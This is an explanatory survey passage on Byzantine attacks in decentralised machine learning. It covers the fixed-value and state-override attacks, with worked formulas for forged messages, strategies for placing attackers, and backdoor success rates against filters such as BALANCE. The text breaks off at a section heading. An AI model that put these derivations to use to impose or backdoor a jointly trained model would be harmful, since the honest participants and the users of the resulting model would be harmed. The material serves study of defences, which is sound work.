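# Byzantine attacks on decentralised learning that impose a chosen model or exclude a chosen user

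## How a model is trained without a central server

Decentralised learning lets several participants train one machine-learning model together without a central server, while each keeps its training data to itself. Each participant holds its own copy of the model, improves it on local data, and exchanges copies with a few neighbours in a network. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cars that film the road and learn from one another to detect traffic lights, lanes and pedestrians.

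A participant cannot see how a neighbour produced the model it sent, and a dishonest neighbour can send anything. Under certain conditions, one dishonest participant can lead all the others to a model it chooses, or exclude a single honest participant from the joint training while the rest continue. Understanding these attacks requires little more than weighted averages.

### One round of training

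A model can be treated as a vector, an ordered list of numbers called parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. The list can be very long. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by peers that could join and leave freely. Its protocol differs from the one described below because the peers exchange heavily compressed updates instead of averaging whole models with their neighbours. One can add or average two models of the same design entry by entry, and the arithmetic works just as well if one of them is malicious.

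Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, describe the usual procedure. All participants start from the same parameters and then repeat three steps:

1. Local training. Each participant works out, on a sample of its own data, which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's errors, and makes that change.
2. Exchange. Each participant sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
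3. Aggregation. Each participant combines what it has received with its own model, and the result is its starting point for the next round.

In symbols, let $x_i^t$ be participant $i$'s model at the start of round $t$, let $g_i$ be the gradient (the direction in which the error on local data rises fastest), and let $\eta$ be the step size. Local training gives

$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t),$$

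where the half in the superscript only marks a model that has had its training step and not yet its averaging step. Plain averaging, the simplest kind of aggregation, is then

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}.$$

The number $W_{ij}$ is a mixing weight, the fixed share that $i$ gives to $j$'s model. It is zero when $i$ and $j$ are not neighbours, and $W_{ii}$ is the share that $i$ keeps for its own model. Training and averaging can happen in either order. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose algorithm is the standard reference, note in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* that swapping the two steps does not hurt their analysis.

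Take three participants in a line, A–B–C, whose models have a single parameter each, and suppose that local training has left them at 0, 9 and 3. The average is 4. Let each link carry a weight of 1/3. B then keeps 1/3 for its own model, while A and C, with one neighbour apiece, keep 2/3. One round of plain averaging gives:

- A: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 = 3
- B: 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 4
- C: 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 3 = 5

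A second averaging step gives 3⅓, 4 and 4⅔, and each later step shrinks the distance to 4 by a third. C's value reaches A through B, although A and C never exchange messages.

### Why the weights must balance

The literature usually requires the table of weights to be symmetric ($W_{ij} = W_{ji}$), with every row and every column summing to one. If the weights are also non-negative, the table is called "doubly stochastic". Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017) use the row and column conditions for different purposes in their proof in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*.

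The columns keep the total fixed. Column $j$ lists the shares that everyone gives to $j$'s model, so if it sums to one, $j$'s value enters the next round exactly once in all:

$$\sum_i x_i^{t+1} = \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij} x_j^t = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big) x_j^t = \sum_j x_j^t.$$

The rows bring the participants together. If a row sums to one, the new value is a true average and cannot lie outside the range of the old ones. In a connected network, after enough rounds, everybody's value contains at least some share $\beta > 0$ of everybody else's starting value, and by then the gap between the largest and the smallest value has shrunk to at most $1 - 2\beta$ times what it was. Repeat this and the gap goes to zero. Participants who agree on one value, and whose total has not changed, can only have agreed on the average of their starting values. (Each participant must also keep some weight for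 itself. Two participants who simply adopted each other's value would swap for ever.)

In the example, suppose instead that everyone gives equal shares to itself and its neighbours. A moves to 4.5, B to 4 and C to 6. The rows still sum to one, but the columns do not, and the total rises from 12 to 14.5. The three still agree eventually, but on about 4.71 instead of the original average of 4, because B's value now counts for 3/7 of the result instead of 1/3. Raynal and colleagues state the symmetric requirement but give equal shares to all neighbours in their experiments. Equal shares are symmetric only when any two neighbours have the same number of neighbours, which is true in only one of their two networks. This does not protect anyone from their attacks, but it means that "the average of the honest models" slightly misdescribes where honest training would have gone.

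A common rule that does balance, and the one used in the example, gives the link between $i$ and $j$ a weight of $1/(1+\max(d_i, d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of $i$'s neighbours. The remaining weight goes to $i$'s own model. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) use this rule in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. It requires only that neighbours tell each other how many links they have. Neighbours may lie about this, but He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that lying gains them little, because a neighbour that understates its links can never raise its weight at $i$ above $1/(1+d_i)$.

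Some methods do not need both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix to sum to one. *DICE* (2025) notes convergence guarantees for matrices where only the rows do, and *Optimizing Stochastic Gradient Push under Broadcast Communications* (2026) covers Push-Sum, an algorithm that needs only the columns to sum to one.

### With a server

In federated learning, the better-known alternative, participants also train locally, but they send their results to a server, which combines them and returns the same model to everyone. In the notation above, this is equivalent to a network in which all $n$ participants are linked to each other and every weight is $1/n$. The server is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Lian and colleagues found that removing it could make training up to ten times faster on slow networks, because the busiest machine then exchanges models only with its neighbours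 rather than with all $n$ participants. *Giskard* (2026), a proposal for robust and private aggregation, notes that the server's operator also retains control over the training objective, the model's architecture and the aggregation rule. However, the server can act as a gatekeeper, and a poisoned model is harder to detect without one.

### Network shapes and uneven data

Four network shapes recur in the experiments. In a ring, each participant has two neighbours. A torus is a grid whose opposite edges join up, so each participant has four neighbours. A dumbbell is two dense groups joined by a single link. In a complete network, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else.

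The network's shape determines how fast information spreads. In a complete network with equal weights, one averaging step is enough for exact agreement. Nedić and colleagues show that, with slightly more conservative weights than those above, the number of steps needed to shrink disagreement by a given factor grows at most in proportion to $n$ on a torus and to $n^2$ on a line.

A dumbbell is slow because everything one group learns about the other has to cross the bridge. He et al. measure this with the spectral gap $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 such that each averaging step cuts disagreement to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous size. In their dumbbell with ten participants on each side, $\gamma$ was 0.0154, which works out at about 45 averaging steps to halve the slowest-shrinking disagreement. Adding one random link between the groups raised $\gamma$ to 0.0286, which reduces this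 to about 24 steps.

Slow mixing would matter less if everyone had the same kind of data. Such data are called IID, for "independent and identically distributed"; heterogeneity is the extent to which participants' data differ. The standard way to create heterogeneity in experiments is to divide MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by class. Raynal and colleagues did this among their users, and He and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the dumbbell and 5 to 9 to the other. A participant that has only seen low digits cannot learn to read an 8 from its own data, so it depends on the information that comes over the bridge.

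Differences between participants' data make defence harder, because an honest model trained on different data looks odd to its neighbours, much as a malicious one does. He et al. tested their dumbbell network with no attacker, and three existing filters meant to protect against malicious models still left the low-digit group at 50% accuracy, because the only model that came from the other side looked like an outlier. The same group did well when the data were IID. Their own filter, self-centred clipping, shortens the difference between a neighbour's model and one's own instead of discarding the neighbour's model. Whether exclusion hurts a user also depends on how much the data differ. If everyone's data are alike, a user with a decent sample may lose very little by training alone.

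### The attacker

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything instead of following the protocol. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals problem" in distributed computing, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan although other generals are traitors. The term covers broken machines as well as hostile ones, but the cases here are deliberate attacks, usually by a single participant.

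In the threat model of He and colleagues, a Byzantine participant can act only through what it sends to its own neighbours. It cannot directly alter an honest participant's model or tamper with messages between two honest participants.

Most of this work assumes an omniscient attacker, who knows every message, link and mixing weight in the network. He and colleagues also let the attacker know the honest participants' data, whereas Raynal and colleagues do not. Gabrielli and Tolomei defend the assumption that the attacker knows the network by arguing that a system's security should not depend on secrecy. The assumption is sensible when the aim is to prove a defence sound, since a defence that survives an attacker who sees everything also survives a weaker one. An attack's success under this assumption is less convincing as evidence that it would work in practice. Raynal and colleagues themselves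 call such knowledge very unlikely in a real deployment, where a participant sees only what its neighbours send.

The attacker's other advantage is that it can send different models to different neighbours in the same round, which is known in distributed computing as equivocation. If all participants can communicate directly with each other, secure broadcast protocols can guarantee that all honest participants hold identical copies of each message. These protocols are not available in a sparse network, where two of the attacker's neighbours may have no direct link over which to compare what they received.

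Because of this, the number of attackers is a poor measure of the danger. He and colleagues use the total mixing weight that an honest participant $i$ gives to Byzantine neighbours,

$$\delta_i = \sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}} W_{ij}.$$

In the torus network used by Raynal and colleagues, one of the nine participants is the attacker. It is connected to four of the eight honest users, each of whom has four neighbours. The attacker's model therefore gets a quarter of the weight when one of these users averages its neighbours' models equally, or a fifth if the user includes its own model in the average. In their dumbbell network, the attacker is directly connected to only two honest users, who have five neighbours each.

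### Honest users must stay connected

An attacker's position in the network matters so much that nearly all analyses begin by ruling out the worst positions. They assume that the honest subgraph, which is what remains after removing every Byzantine participant and its links, is connected. In the line A–B–C, this assumption fails if B is the attacker. A then learns about C only through B, which can invent what it passes on, and no aggregation rule at A can recover what C really sent. No defence can therefore make it possible to train on the combined data of A and C.

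Some earlier papers, cited by He and colleagues, require the honest subgraph to stay connected even after losing as many further links as there are attackers. A dumbbell with a single bridge cannot meet this condition. The weaker rule, that the honest subgraph be connected, admits such networks, but it is a yes-or-no test, and a connected network can still be very easy to split. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore use a graded measure called algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the network's links and their weights. It is zero when the honest subgraph is disconnected and larger the harder that subgraph is to split. They add that the same network may satisfy a given threshold or miss it, depending on which participants are Byzantine. Experimenters have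 no common practice for placing attackers. Gabrielli and Tolomei list studies that place them at random, at hand-picked spots, or at the last few numbers on the list of participants.

The requirement also rules out a trivial kind of exclusion, in which an attacker that is a user's only link to the others isolates that user by sending no messages. It is more surprising if a user with working links to honest neighbours learns nothing from them.

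### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker may want to lower accuracy, either overall or on a few inputs chosen in advance. The error rate of the honest users' models measures the attack's success.

An attacker may want to prevent agreement among the honest models. The dissensus attack, designed by He and colleagues, pushes these models away from one another. Their distance from their common average measures the disagreement.

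An attacker may want to impose a chosen model, called the target model. The attack succeeds if the distance between the honest participants' models and the target shrinks towards zero. The honest participants' models then agree, and training appears to converge normally. The target could be a useless model, which would lower accuracy, or one that performs well on ordinary inputs but contains a hidden function that serves the attacker.

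An attacker may instead want to exclude a chosen user, so that the victim gains nothing from the collaboration and the others gain nothing from the victim. The victim's model must be evaluated separately, because a single accuracy figure for the whole network can mislead when the other participants are doing tolerably well.

In 2023, Raynal and colleagues put forward two aims that they said earlier attacks on decentralised learning had not pursued: imposing a chosen model and excluding a chosen user.

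## One attacker against plain averaging

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, proved that one participant can take control of plain averaging by sending the same value in every round. If everyone else averages and trains as prescribed, they all converge to that value. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the others' models, data or mixing weights, and it can send the same message to all its neighbours.

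For the attack to work, a chain of links must lead from the attacker to every honest participant, and the step size of local training must shrink to zero over time. Theorists usually assume shrinking steps anyway, because honest participants can't settle exactly on the value that is best for their combined data without them.

### The fixed-value attack

This example reuses the line A–B–C, with a weight of 1/3 on each link and no local training. C is now the attacker and sends 10 in every round. A starts at 0 and B starts at 9.

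- After one round, A is at 3 and B is at 6⅓.
- After two rounds, A is at about 4.1 and B at about 6.4.
- After 20 rounds, A is at about 9.5 and B at about 9.7.

From then on, the remaining distance to 10 shrinks by about 13% each round. If C had started at 10 and then averaged like the others, all three would have converged to 6⅓.

The weight matrix shows why. With C as the attacker it becomes

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

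Only C's row has changed, and it now gives C's own value a weight of one and everyone else's a weight of zero. The rows still sum to one but the columns no longer do, so the total of the three values can change. To find where the participants meet, Sundaram and Gharesifard look for a row of weights $q$ with $qW = q$, which gives a weighted total that a round of averaging leaves unchanged. In honest, balanced averaging, $q$ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the participants meet at the ordinary average. With C fixed, $q$ is (0, 0, 1), so the weighted total is C's own value and all three can meet only there.

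Local training pulls the honest participants away from the attacker's value, but only by a limited distance. If no honest loss has a slope steeper than $L$, training in round $t$ can move a participant by at most $\eta_t L$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Averaging removes a fixed fraction of the participants' distance from the attacker's value. That distance therefore stays within some multiple of $\eta_t L$ and goes to zero as the step size does.

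If the step size stops shrinking at some small value, the attacker does not fully reach its target. Suppose an honest participant repeatedly averages its value equally with an attacker's fixed 10, then moves a tenth of the way towards its own optimum, 2. It settles at about 8.5. If it moves only a hundredth of the way each time, it settles at about 9.8. In practice, a patient attacker therefore gets close to its target, and it gets closer when the honest participants take smaller steps.

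Sundaram and Gharesifard compare the attack to "stubborn agents" in mathematical models of opinion. In these models, people repeatedly average their views with those of their acquaintances, and one person who never gives way eventually brings everyone else round. (If two stubborn people hold different views, the others end up somewhere in between, so several attackers would need to agree on a target.)

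The proof requires only that the training steps be bounded and shrink to zero. The model can have more than one parameter, and the losses need not have any particular shape. *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding result for models with many parameters, in a protocol where randomly chosen pairs of participants exchange models. Each attacker also disguises itself by sending the target plus random noise that fades exponentially, so its messages fluctuate at first, as an honest participant's would. The honest participants still converge to the target if they stay connected to one another over time and keep receiving messages from an attacker.

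The attacker is fairly easy to spot because it begins near the target and ends there, whereas an honest participant moves to the target from its own starting point. A participant can therefore compare each neighbour's first and last values over many runs and suspect the one that has hardly moved. Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to make this kind of judgement, and in their simulations the networks did better than hand-designed scores. The test was easy in some respects, with nine participants, a two-parameter problem, and 30,000 labelled training samples for learning to notice an attack. The method also assumes that the attackers' starting values differ on average from the honest ones.

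### An attacker that follows the protocol

A more careful attacker can avoid standing still. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved a limit that covers every algorithm, not just averaging. If an algorithm always finds the exact joint optimum when everyone is honest, whatever convex losses they hold, then a single attacker can make everyone arrive at any value it likes, and nobody can detect it. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads to a lowest point.)

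Quadratic losses make the reason plain. Let participant $i$ have the loss $(x-m_i)^2$, which is lowest at its own optimum $m_i$. The sum of such losses is lowest at the average of the optima. Three honest participants with optima 1, 2 and 3 should therefore agree on 2. An attacker joins them and wants them to agree on 10, so it solves

$$\frac{1+2+3+m}{4}=10, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m=34.$$

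The attacker then follows the protocol exactly as an honest participant whose optimum is 34 would. If such a participant did exist, which is possible, 10 would be the correct answer and the algorithm would have to find it. The messages are identical in both cases, so the algorithm also finds 10 when the participant is an attacker.

The attacker has to claim a more extreme optimum as the group grows, because it must outweigh everyone else. With 99 honest participants whose optima average 2, it would have to claim an optimum of 802.

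In the general proof, the attacker picks a loss whose slope at the target exactly cancels the combined slope of all the honest losses. In the example, the honest slopes at 10 are 18, 16 and 14, which add up to 48, so the attacker's is −48. Sundaram and Gharesifard assume the attacker knows everyone's private loss, so it can calculate this slope. The attacker can also succeed with less information. If it pretends to have the loss $c\,|x-10|$, with any $c \ge 48$, the joint optimum is again exactly 10. It then needs only a rough upper limit on the size of the combined honest slope at 10, and its claimed optimum is 10, an unremarkable value.

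Both tricks depend on the honest participants not knowing what a normal loss looks like. If everyone knows that every loss has the form $|x-m_i|$, with a slope of at most one, the joint optimum is the median of the $m_i$. With honest optima of 1, 2 and 3, an attacker that claims 34, or any larger number, can move the median no further than 3. Sundaram and Gharesifard point out the extreme case in which every possible loss has the same optimum, so each participant can find it alone, however many attackers there are.

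"Undetected" needs the same qualification. In *Detection and Isolation of Adversaries in Decentralized Optimization for Non-Strongly Convex Objectives*, Ravi and Scaglione (2019) studied attackers of this kind, which follow the protocol but replace their local losses. They found that in sufficiently structured problems their method exposes such attackers, and the honest participants can then cut them off. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows any convex honest losses, but it means the theorem is a poor guide to problems where honest participants resemble one another.

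If participants are similar enough, they can even find the exact honest optimum despite attackers. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, report that when everyone can communicate with everyone else, this is possible with $f$ attackers if and only if a condition called 2f-redundancy holds. Roughly, the condition is that leaving out any $2f$ participants' losses would not change the optimum. It requires that nobody's data be indispensable, so the protection is unavailable to participants who each know something the others don't, although they gain the most from collaborating.

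### What resilience costs

Pirani and colleagues conclude that, without such redundancy, a "loss in optimality" is unavoidable for a resilient algorithm. The algorithm can guarantee that honest participants will end up in a certain region, but not that they will reach the optimum.

Sundaram and Gharesifard propose a filter of this kind. To tolerate up to $F$ attackers among its neighbours, each participant discards up to $F$ of the highest received values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, then averages the rest. If the network is well enough connected, the honest participants converge on a value between the smallest and largest of their individual optima. In the example with optima of 1, 2 and 3, if all four participants are linked and the attacker sends everyone the same value, the three honest participants end between 1 and 3 instead of at 10.

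The guarantee holds because a participant keeps an attacker's value only if it lies within the range of the honest values in that participant's neighbourhood, including its own. Averaging therefore never takes a participant outside the range of the honest values. If the whole group drifts above the largest honest optimum, local training brings every honest participant's value back down.

The attacker can still influence the result considerably within the range. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five participants, all linked to one another. Three honest participants each have an optimum of 0, a fourth has an optimum of 9, and the fifth is the attacker.

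1. The attacker copies the three. To them, the fourth participant's value is now the single highest, so they discard it, and everyone drifts towards 0.
2. When the fourth participant has come close to 0, the attacker jumps above it. The others now discard the attacker's value and listen to the fourth participant again, so the group moves towards a compromise between 0 and 9.
3. The attacker returns to copying the three, and the cycle starts again.

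The honest participants' models agree with one another throughout and stay within the permitted range, but they never stop changing. During the first stage, a filter meant to remove an attacker instead removes an honest participant with unusual data, at a time the attacker chooses.

The filter can do this even with no attacker present. Suppose a network has a core of participants who are all linked to one another, and a fringe one third as large. Each fringe participant has three links to the core, and each core participant has exactly one neighbour in the fringe. Everyone is honest. The core's optimum is 0 and the fringe's is 8, and since the fringe makes up a quarter of the network, the joint optimum is 2. But a core participant that tolerates one attacker among its neighbours must allow for its only fringe neighbour lying. If all the fringe participants were lying, and really belonged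 with the core, the only acceptable answer would be 0. The two situations look the same, so any algorithm that guarantees this tolerance must return 0 in both. When everyone is honest, a quarter of the participants therefore contribute nothing to the result.

All of this concerns models with a single parameter and convex losses. Sundaram and Gharesifard restrict themselves to that case because attackers make even the simple problem hard. With more parameters, the region between the individual optima may not contain the joint optimum at all, as Pirani and colleagues note. Take two participants and two parameters:

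$$f_1 = 100x^2 + y^2, \qquad f_2 = (x-1)^2 + 100(y-1)^2.$$

Their individual optima are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The sum of their losses is lowest at about (0.01, 0.99), far from the straight line between the two optima, because each participant's loss depends strongly on a different parameter. A filter that kept participants on that line would prevent them from reaching this minimum.

Pirani and colleagues describe a method that handles several parameters, but it needs more connections as the model grows. For one attacker per neighbourhood and a model of 1,000 parameters, every participant would need at least 2,002 neighbours. The theorem about exact algorithms does not strictly apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the exact optimum. The fixed-value attack still applies, since it requires neither convex losses nor an exact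 algorithm.

### Reaching a distant participant with one message

The fixed-value attack takes many rounds. Guo and colleagues show how much an attacker can do with a single message. In their theorem, it wants to add a chosen vector $v$ to the model of a participant $\tau$ links away. Everyone gives equal shares to its own model and its neighbours' models, so a participant with $d$ neighbours gives each model a share of $1/(d+1)$. Whatever the attacker adds to its message shrinks by this factor at every hop. It therefore enlarges the addition in advance:

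$$\text{message} = x_{\text{attacker}} + v\prod_{s=1}^{\tau}(d_s+1).$$

Here $x_{\text{attacker}}$ is the model the attacker would have sent if it were honest, and $d_1,\dots,d_\tau$ are the neighbour counts of the participants along the way, including the victim.

Suppose everyone has four neighbours and the victim is two links from the attacker. The factor is 5 × 5 = 25, so the attacker adds $25v$ to its message. In the first round, the participant between them averages five models, one of which is off by $25v$, so its own model shifts by $5v$. In the second round, the victim averages five models, one of which is off by $5v$, so its model shifts by $v$.

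The proof assumes that only one path leads from the attacker to the victim, but many networks have several. On a large torus, two participants who are diagonal to each other have two neighbours in common. Both neighbours pass on a shift of $5v$, so the victim's model moves by $2v$ instead of $v$. The attacker can correct for this by adding $12.5v$. In general, it should divide $v$ by the entry of the matrix $W^\tau$ that links it to the victim, since that entry adds up the contributions of all routes that take exactly $\tau$ rounds. Extra paths let the attacker add a smaller shift, but it has to know more of the network to get the size right.

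The attack is less precise than the formula suggests. The attacker's neighbours each shift by $5v$, five times as much as the intended victim, and the disturbance keeps spreading after it reaches the victim. The size of the message also grows exponentially with distance. At ten links, if each participant has four neighbours, the factor is almost ten million. Even a crude filter would catch such a message, and Guo and colleagues' filter begins by dropping the neighbours' models that are farthest from the participant's own. Their experiments use other attacks, such as random models and models with reversed signs, so they do not show how well the scaled message would work in real training.

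Adding a vector $v$ to the victim's model is also easier than imposing a chosen model, because the attacker needs to know only the mixing weights along the path to the victim. To impose a model, it must also know what the victim's model would otherwise have been, or else cancel what the victim's honest neighbours send.

### How far influence travels

Under the fixed-value attack, the attacker's position affects only how soon it succeeds. But training stops after a limited number of rounds, so an attacker in a remote part of the network may run out of time. Gabrielli and Tolomei proposed Byzantine Placement Influence, a measure of how much of the network a set of attackers can reach before training stops.

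They picture attackers that send an honest model plus a small push, always in the same direction, in every round. The entry of $W^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the share of $k$'s push that arrives at $i$ after exactly $t$ averaging steps. Adding up these shares over all $T$ rounds gives $i$'s total exposure to $k$. The measure is the average exposure of the honest participants to all the attackers:

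$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\ \sum_{k\in B}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik},$$

where $H$ is the set of honest participants and $B$ the set of attackers.

A ring of six participants is small enough to work out by hand. Everyone has two neighbours, so all the weights are 1/3. With one attacker and three rounds, the honest participants' exposure is:

| | One link away | Two links away | Three links away |
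|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| After 3 steps | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/27 |
| Total | 7/9 | 2/9 | 2/27 |

The attacker's neighbours receive more than ten times as much exposure as the participant on the opposite side. The average exposure across the five honest participants is about 0.41.

On a ring, honest participants are more exposed on average to two attackers when the attackers are spread out. If the attackers sit opposite each other, every honest participant is one link from one of them and two links from the other, and the average exposure is exactly 1. If they sit side by side, it is only about 0.65, because they mostly reach the same participants.

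Earlier studies had looked for simpler rules for placing attackers. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) placed them at the participants that score highest on a measure of individual importance, such as the number of neighbours or PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The attackers planted a backdoor, a hidden response to images that carry a mark they chose. In networks of 60 participants, attackers who controlled 5% of the participants achieved a high success rate without reducing accuracy on unmarked images. An attacker that could see only 20% of the network could still plant the backdoor.

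Syros and colleagues concluded that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links, are the most vulnerable. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, because their scale-free network had 576 links and their random one had 166. Malicious models therefore had more routes in the scale-free network, whether or not they started at a hub.

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and spread the attackers out. Its method, MaxSpAN-FL, draws a region around each participant and repeatedly picks as the next attacker the participant whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen. A second version can then move attackers towards more central positions, depending on the shape of the network. It typically did 14.5% to 46.2% more damage than the alternatives.

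In an earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (2023), the same group used eigenvector centrality as a point of comparison. This measure ranks participants highly if their neighbours also rank highly. Piaseczny and colleagues later argued that it is a poor guide to where to place attackers, because choosing the highest-ranked participants does not maximise a lower bound that they derive for the damage. That argument is not conclusive on its own, since a placement that does not maximise the bound can still do the most damage. A more intuitive explanation is that the highest-ranked participants often sit in the same dense part of the network, like the two attackers side by side on the ring.

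Gabrielli and Tolomei compared these rules in networks of 50 participants, five of them attackers, over 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. They chose six kinds of network with similar numbers of links, which avoids the problem in the study by Syros and colleagues. In their backdoor test, each attacker put a small white square on a fifth of its training images and labelled them all as zeros. Success means that an honest participant's model reads other digits with such a square as a zero. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

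| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spread out (MaxSpAN-FL) | Placement Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of dense groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (groups with more cross-links) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Uneven communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Linked by physical distance | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

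In the two networks built from equal groups, the attackers' placement makes little difference, because no position is much better than any other. In networks with hubs or a core, careful placement can triple the success rate. The scale-free network is among the safest if the attackers are placed at random, since most participants have few links, but its hubs are dangerous when an attacker can choose to take them over.

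The new measure does best or nearly best everywhere, but its lead over the simpler rules is less certain than it looks from the averages, because Gabrielli and Tolomei ran each test only five times and some results varied widely. They also describe only the basic version of MaxSpAN-FL, which lacks the step that accounts for central positions, and MaxSpAN-FL did badly in networks with central positions.

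They also tested a cruder attack, in which the attackers add a large push in a shared direction. It lowered accuracy by 13.1 to 19.8 percentage points with random placement and by 20.5 to 21.3 points with placement by the new measure. Each push was 64 times as long as the attacker's own model was when the attack began. A push of that size is acceptable in a test of plain averaging, which excludes nothing, but the result gives little evidence about networks with a filter.

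Backdoors are subtler, and they fade with distance. When Gabrielli and Tolomei planted one at a single position on a ring, it survived for only some links from its source. Unlike stubborn attackers, these attackers average with their honest neighbours and train at the normal rate, and only their data are false. Each averaging step dilutes the backdoor, while honest participants keep training on clean images. The backdoor can still travel beyond the attackers' immediate neighbours because honest participants pass on what they have absorbed, but a lone attacker needs a good position or a more forceful method to spread it to a whole network.

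Attacker placement can also change how well a defence appears to work. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published test of BALANCE, a filter that accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the participant's own. Four of the 20 participants were attackers. With the original placement, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time in a random network and 16.0% of the time on a ring. Moving the four attackers to positions chosen using the new measure raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. The ring result is partly due to connectivity, since attackers spread around a ring cut the honest participants into separate groups.

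## The state-override attack, which replaces honest models with a chosen one

The fixed-value attack is slow because each neighbour averages the attacker's message with models from honest participants. In the state-override attack, the attacker works out what those honest models will contribute, then sends a message that cancels their contribution and adds the target model. If the neighbour uses plain averaging, a single message replaces its model completely. Raynal and colleagues used the attack to impose a chosen model on a whole network.

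### Deriving the message

Let $b$ be the attacker, $i$ one of its neighbours, $x^*$ the target model and $m_i$ the message that $b$ sends to $i$. Under plain averaging, $i$'s next model is

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,x_j^{t+1/2} + W_{ib}\,m_i.$$

The sum includes $i$'s own model after local training. If the attacker knows this sum, it can set the left-hand side to $x^*$ and solve for $m_i$:

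$$m_i = \frac{x^* - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,x_j^{t+1/2}}{W_{ib}}.$$

Suppose models have a single parameter. Participant $i$ averages its own model, which is at 2, with those of two honest neighbours, at 3 and 4, and the attacker's, giving each a weight of 1/4. The attacker's target is 10. The honest models contribute (2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.25, so the attacker must contribute the remaining 7.75, and it sends 31 because $i$ will divide the message by four. Participant $i$ then computes (2 + 3 + 4 + 31)/4 = 10. For a real model, the attacker repeats this calculation for every parameter, which takes far less computation than a training step.

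The weights sum to one, so the same message can also take this form:

$$m_i = x^* + \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} \frac{W_{ij}}{W_{ib}}\left(x^* - x_j^{t+1/2}\right).$$

In the example, this is 10 + 8 + 7 + 6. The message exceeds the target by the honest models' total shortfall. The excess grows as the attacker's weight shrinks. If $i$ averaged 100 models equally and the 99 honest ones had an average of 3, the attacker would have to send 703.

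The overshoot also fades as the attack succeeds. Once $i$ and its honest neighbours are all at 10, the attacker only has to send 10. The attacker's messages are therefore easiest to detect in the first few rounds.

An attacker that claims a false optimum, as in Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem, solves a similar equation, but only once, and then follows the protocol. The state-override attacker solves a new equation for every neighbour in every round.

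### Where the attack comes from

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) set out the algebra before the attack was developed. It proved that if a server combines its workers' gradients in a weighted sum, one malicious worker can make the result any vector it likes. The proof uses essentially the message above, in which the worker subtracts the others' weighted gradients from its chosen vector and divides the result by its own weight.

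Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) brought the idea to decentralised learning in *On the Privacy of Decentralized Machine Learning* and named it the state-override attack. They studied how much a malicious neighbour could learn about a user's private data. In federated learning, a malicious server is dangerous because it decides which model each user trains next, and it can choose one that makes the user's reply reveal training data. A malicious neighbour can gain the same control by cancelling everything else in the victim's average. Without the attack, even a victim's only neighbour supplies just half of that average if the victim gives equal weight to its own model.

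Overwriting a model helps a spy in another way. The attacker knows the exact model the victim starts from, so it can subtract that model from the victim's next message to get the victim's training step. In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues recovered the victim's starting model by other means and used such a step to reconstruct images from a batch of 16.

The 2023 paper by Raynal and colleagues lists the state-override attack as new, although it cites the privacy paper for the cancelling step. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) credits the attack to the privacy paper. The 2023 version differs mainly in its purpose, which is to take over the final model of the whole network, though the fixed-value attack of 2016 had already achieved this. The 2023 version also allows unequal mixing weights, and the paper tests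 it against a filter.

### Several neighbours, and everyone else

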